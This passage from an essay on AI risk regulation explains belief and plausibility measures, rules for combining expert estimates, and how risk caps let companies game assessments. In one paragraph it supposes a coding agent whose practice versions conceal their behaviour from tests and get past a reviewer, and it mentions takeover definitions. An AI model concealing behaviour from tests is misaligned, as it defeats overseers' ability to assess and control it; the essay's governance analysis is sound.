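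Lohn would still have policymakers ask for a probability, but he would also have them ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help the regulator of the coding agent decide what to do next. Suppose an expert assigns 0.005 to harm, 0.595 to no harm and 0.4 to ignorance. The probability of harm is about 0.8%, but the 40% ignorance is a reason to order more tests before approving anything.

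The regulator would still have to decide which number to cap. In this example, Belief is 0.5% and Plausibility is 40.5%. If the regulator capped Plausibility, it would stop almost every new system, because Plausibility is high wherever evidence is scarce. It would approve systems that nobody had studied if it capped Belief instead.

Combining experts adds another choice. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe.

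| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule redistributes the conflict between the experts in proportion to their other answers, while Yager's counts it as ignorance. Both assume independent evidence, so neither suits a panel whose members all read the same briefing pack. Lohn recommends a form of logarithmic pooling for shared evidence. The rules can give very different results, which he considers an important shortcoming. He aims to help people understand and communicate what they don't know, and doesn't claim that Belief and Plausibility are more accurate than probability.

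### What a decision implies without a stated probability

When a regulator permits or stops a release, it acts as though it had estimated the probability of harm, even if it refuses to state one. Suppose it values the benefits of the release at $5 million and the possible harm at $500 million. If it wants the best expected outcome, it will approve the release if it thinks the chance of harm is below 1% and refuse if it thinks the chance is higher. Stating its estimate lets others question the figure and check whether the next developer faces the same standard.

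But the decision doesn't show the regulator's precise estimate. The regulator could approve the system whether it put the chance of harm at 0.8% or 0.001%. Refusal could also mean that it considers harm unlikely but doesn't want to take the risk when it knows so little, or that it values the harm at more than $500 million. Even so, the regulator can't compare benefits with harms without some view of whether the chance is above or below 1%.

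This is a good reason to ask experts for probabilities, but not to let the difference between 0.8% and 1.47% automatically decide whether the agent is released. The regulator could instead treat estimates close to the cap as inconclusive and order a test of the assumption that affects them most. For the coding agent, the regulator could ask whether practice agents that conceal their behaviour from the tests are also unusually good at getting past the reviewer. If they are, the stages probably depend on the same unknown factor, and the higher estimate is closer to the truth.

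### How a cap rewards influence over the estimate

If a company can continue its work only while its estimated risk is under a limit, it can gain as much by lowering the estimate as by lowering the risk. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to conclude that their AI is safe, and thinks it hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. Suppose five assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 2.5%. The average is 1.2%, which is over the limit. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to lower their estimate from 2.5% to 1.4%, the average falls to 0.98% and the company can continue its work.

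A company could get its estimate under the limit without anyone lying. The coding agent's developer could hire statisticians to argue that its three stages are independent. An AI company could argue for a narrower definition of takeover, a term the AI Futures Project admits is hard to define. The definition might use an early sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centres, or a late one, such as more than a billion deaths. Choosing a later sign would probably lower the estimate for any given month. A company could also spread a dangerous project over several months so that no single month's estimate exceeded the limit.

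Companies also have influence because they control the evidence. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it when the findings threatened to stop its training. One commenter contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to arrive unannounced.

Governments can also misuse a cap. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Computing power is a cruder measure of danger, but a common limit on it is harder to abuse in this way.

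The AI Futures Project also lists taxes as one possible way to slow AI development. A tax on estimated risk would make small changes near the limit less valuable to companies. Under a 1% cap, reducing the estimate from 1.05% to 0.95% is worth as much to the company as the whole release. If the company instead paid $1 million for every 0.1 percentage points of estimated risk, the same reduction would save it $1 million. But companies would have a reason to influence the estimate at every level of risk, and a rich company could pay to take a risk that the government should have forbidden.
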